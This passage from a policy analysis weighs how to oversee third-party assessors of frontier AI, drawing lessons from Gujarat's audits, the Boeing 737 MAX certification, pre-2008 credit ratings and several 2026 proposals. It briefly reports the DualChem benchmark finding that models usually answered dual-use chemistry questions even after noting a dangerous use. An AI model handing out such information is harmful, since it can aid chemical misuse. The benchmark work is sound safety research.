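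Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, so it could drop a bad one. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and many of their staff may hope to work for the handful of developers they assess. Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An auditor's findings have no comparable force under the White House accord.

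### Boeing and the regulator that lost track

The Gujarat regulator at least knew what it wanted its auditors to measure. A regulator that delegates more of its work may stop understanding the product, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Before each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

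The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long relied on manufacturers' staff to do much of the checking. Boeing selected and paid about 1,500 of its employees to act on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen staff in an FAA office supervised them. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported that the FAA had known too little about Boeing's MCAS software to judge independently whether the company's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing's documents had described the software in fragments, so officials did not see an assessment of the complete system.

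Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could have closed some of these gaps. A 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, and the pilot called the result catastrophic. Several of the FAA's delegates at Boeing knew about the pilot's slow response, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39%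 of the delegates who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

The FAA's failure was only partly due to ignorance. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on pilot training. But the House report also found "grossly insufficient oversight" and cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the fix.

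Aviation had become very safe under this system, and in January 2020 an expert committee advised the transportation secretary to improve delegation instead of ending it. That December, Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who act for it. Choosing these employees well helps, but the supervisor also needs to know when a product changes. An AI assessor should therefore have to tell the government about any important late change to a model.

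### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies, unlike Boeing's delegates, were separate companies, but the banks whose securities they rated chose and paid them. A bank that disliked the rating it expected for a bundle of mortgages could go to another agency. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

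Research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that who paid a credit rating agency affected its ratings. One study compared an agency paid by the issuers of securities with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Another study found that an agency's internal monitoring team made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with clients. But the agencies also badly underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices, so even honest ratings could have been wrong.

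In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to payment in advance, so that they would earn something even if a bank then chose a rival's rating, but banks still selected the agency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

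The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat system. It calls for a US federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly, which would remove two of the main reasons for auditors to be lenient.

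The fees would be voluntary, however. Gujarat required plants to submit audits, although about 30% failed to do so in each year of the study, and money from outside the industry paid the new auditors. If four developers supplied most of the clearinghouse's income, it might lose a quarter of its budget if one left. A threat to leave could therefore make it lenient towards the whole industry, even if no auditor depended on a single client. Compulsory fees or public money would solve this.

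The clearinghouse plan's four main recommendations also do not mention repeating a sample of the auditors' work. Accreditation shows that a firm can do a good audit, but Gujarat's auditors were certified as well. Without back-checks or planted flaws, the clearinghouse would not learn that an auditor was careless until something went wrong.

### Research centres that cannot work for developers

The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed using federally funded research centres for the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the developers they would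 assess.

These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, so they could probably start sooner than a new agency. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services. This arrangement would avoid one of Boeing's problems, because the manufacturer's employees would not do the checks.

The centres would be much less independent of the government. Under the plan, the Defense Department, which buys AI and has been in court with Anthropic, would designate the assessors. A centre that expected its sponsor to dislike a favourable finding about Anthropic might hesitate to report one. Publishing the method and an unclassified summary of each result would help, and so would a sponsor with no part in the dispute.

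### Ball's case for competing private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball wants private bodies to do most of the regulating because he doubts that a central agency would serve the public. He accepts the usual argument that officials tend to defer to companies that know more than they do. He also worries about groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers. A central AI regulator would give these groups one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down or protect their jobs, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review its output.

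Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would set standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose a body or stay out. Those that met their chosen body's standards could not be sued for harm caused by users who misused their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Competition would keep compliance costs down and let the bodies try different methods, including using AI to monitor AI.

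Letting developers choose among private regulators brings back the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's audits and credit ratings. Ball anticipates this. If the commission found a private regulator negligent, it could revoke the regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lenient regulators.

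How well this works depends on how likely the commission is to act. If a lenient body saves a developer $15m a year, and losing legal protection would cost the developer $300m, the developer does better with the lenient body unless the chance of revocation exceeds 5% a year. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument. To use it, the commission would need enough expertise to detect negligence before a disaster, and enough resolve to strip protection from several of the country's most important companies at once.

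Protection from lawsuits would also harm some victims if the private body does a poor job, because they would lose the chance to sue the developer and obtain its internal documents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. One of Ball's alternatives reduces this risk by letting victims sue. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim could try to prove otherwise.

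Ball is right that a central regulator can be captured, and the political interference at the US testing centre shows another danger. But his commission would also be a central body. He would limit its exposure to lobbying by giving it narrow powers and no general authority to write rules. Interest groups would then have less to ask for, but they would still have reason to influence who sits on the commission or which licences it revokes.

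### When a vendor helps build the test

Companies can influence an assessment by helping to design the test. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to governments and companies, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It was the first benchmark from Scale's February 2025 research agreement with CAISSI, the US testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts compiled 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes.

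Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. Even when a model identified a possible dangerous use for a question, it usually answered. This finding is useful because many earlier tests contained only openly harmful requests. But a written test like this could support only part of a safety claim.

The arrangement has sensible features. Max Fenkell, a Scale executive, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that developers do not see the questions. He also said the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions. The centre has a small budget and probably could not have built such a benchmark as quickly alone.

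Scale nevertheless has interests in the outcome. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought about 49% of the company in 2025, though there is no evidence that Scale designed DualChem to favour Meta or anyone else. Scale also hopes to build more tests. Fenkell said it could do so for any subject the government cares about, to provide "a true governmentwide testing capacity". If it did, the government might come to depend on one vendor to define what counts as dangerous, as agencies have depended on contractors for their specifications.

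The centre could keep control by holding its own copy of the questions and the grading software, and by having government chemists write an extra set of questions that Scale never sees. If models ranked very differently on the two sets, the centre would need to investigate. It should also check for itself whether models' benchmark scores predict how much they help people in practical tasks.

### How much skill does a supervisor need?

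Financial auditing gives some idea of what supervision involves. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that has studied AI oversight, describes how US regulators recognise a private body's accounting standards while keeping federal oversight. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. The board must inspect the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

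The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) reports that the vast majority of the board's staff work on inspections, which produce more than 150 public reports a year. According to the blog, there is also reason to suspect that the board is under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. Supervisors of assessors can thus be captured in the same way as supervisors of the companies themselves, especially when the market depends on only a few assessors.

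The earlier estimate of 90 specialists was for a government doing 48 assessments a year itself, covering three subjects for each of 16 releases. If outside assessors did the work and the government repeated one in five, it would repeat about ten a year. One team of 15 could do that, at four weeks per assessment. Covering all three subjects might take six more specialists, and another nine people could accredit assessors, assign them and set the thresholds for failure.

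That makes 30 people, a third of the original number. At $250,000 each, they would cost $7.5m a year, which would fit within the US centre's current $10m budget but leave little for computing. This rough estimate assumes that enough good assessors exist. It also excludes the assessors' fees, so delegation moves much of the cost elsewhere.

These 30 people would need to be at least as skilled as those they supervised, because they would be looking for what a competent assessor had missed. They would also need the legal right to obtain the model. Experts who only read reports will gradually lose touch with the technology, so the government should have them do a few complete assessments themselves each year, starting with the models that differ most from earlier ones. With that practice, they could also take over at short notice if the government had to dismiss an assessor just before a release.
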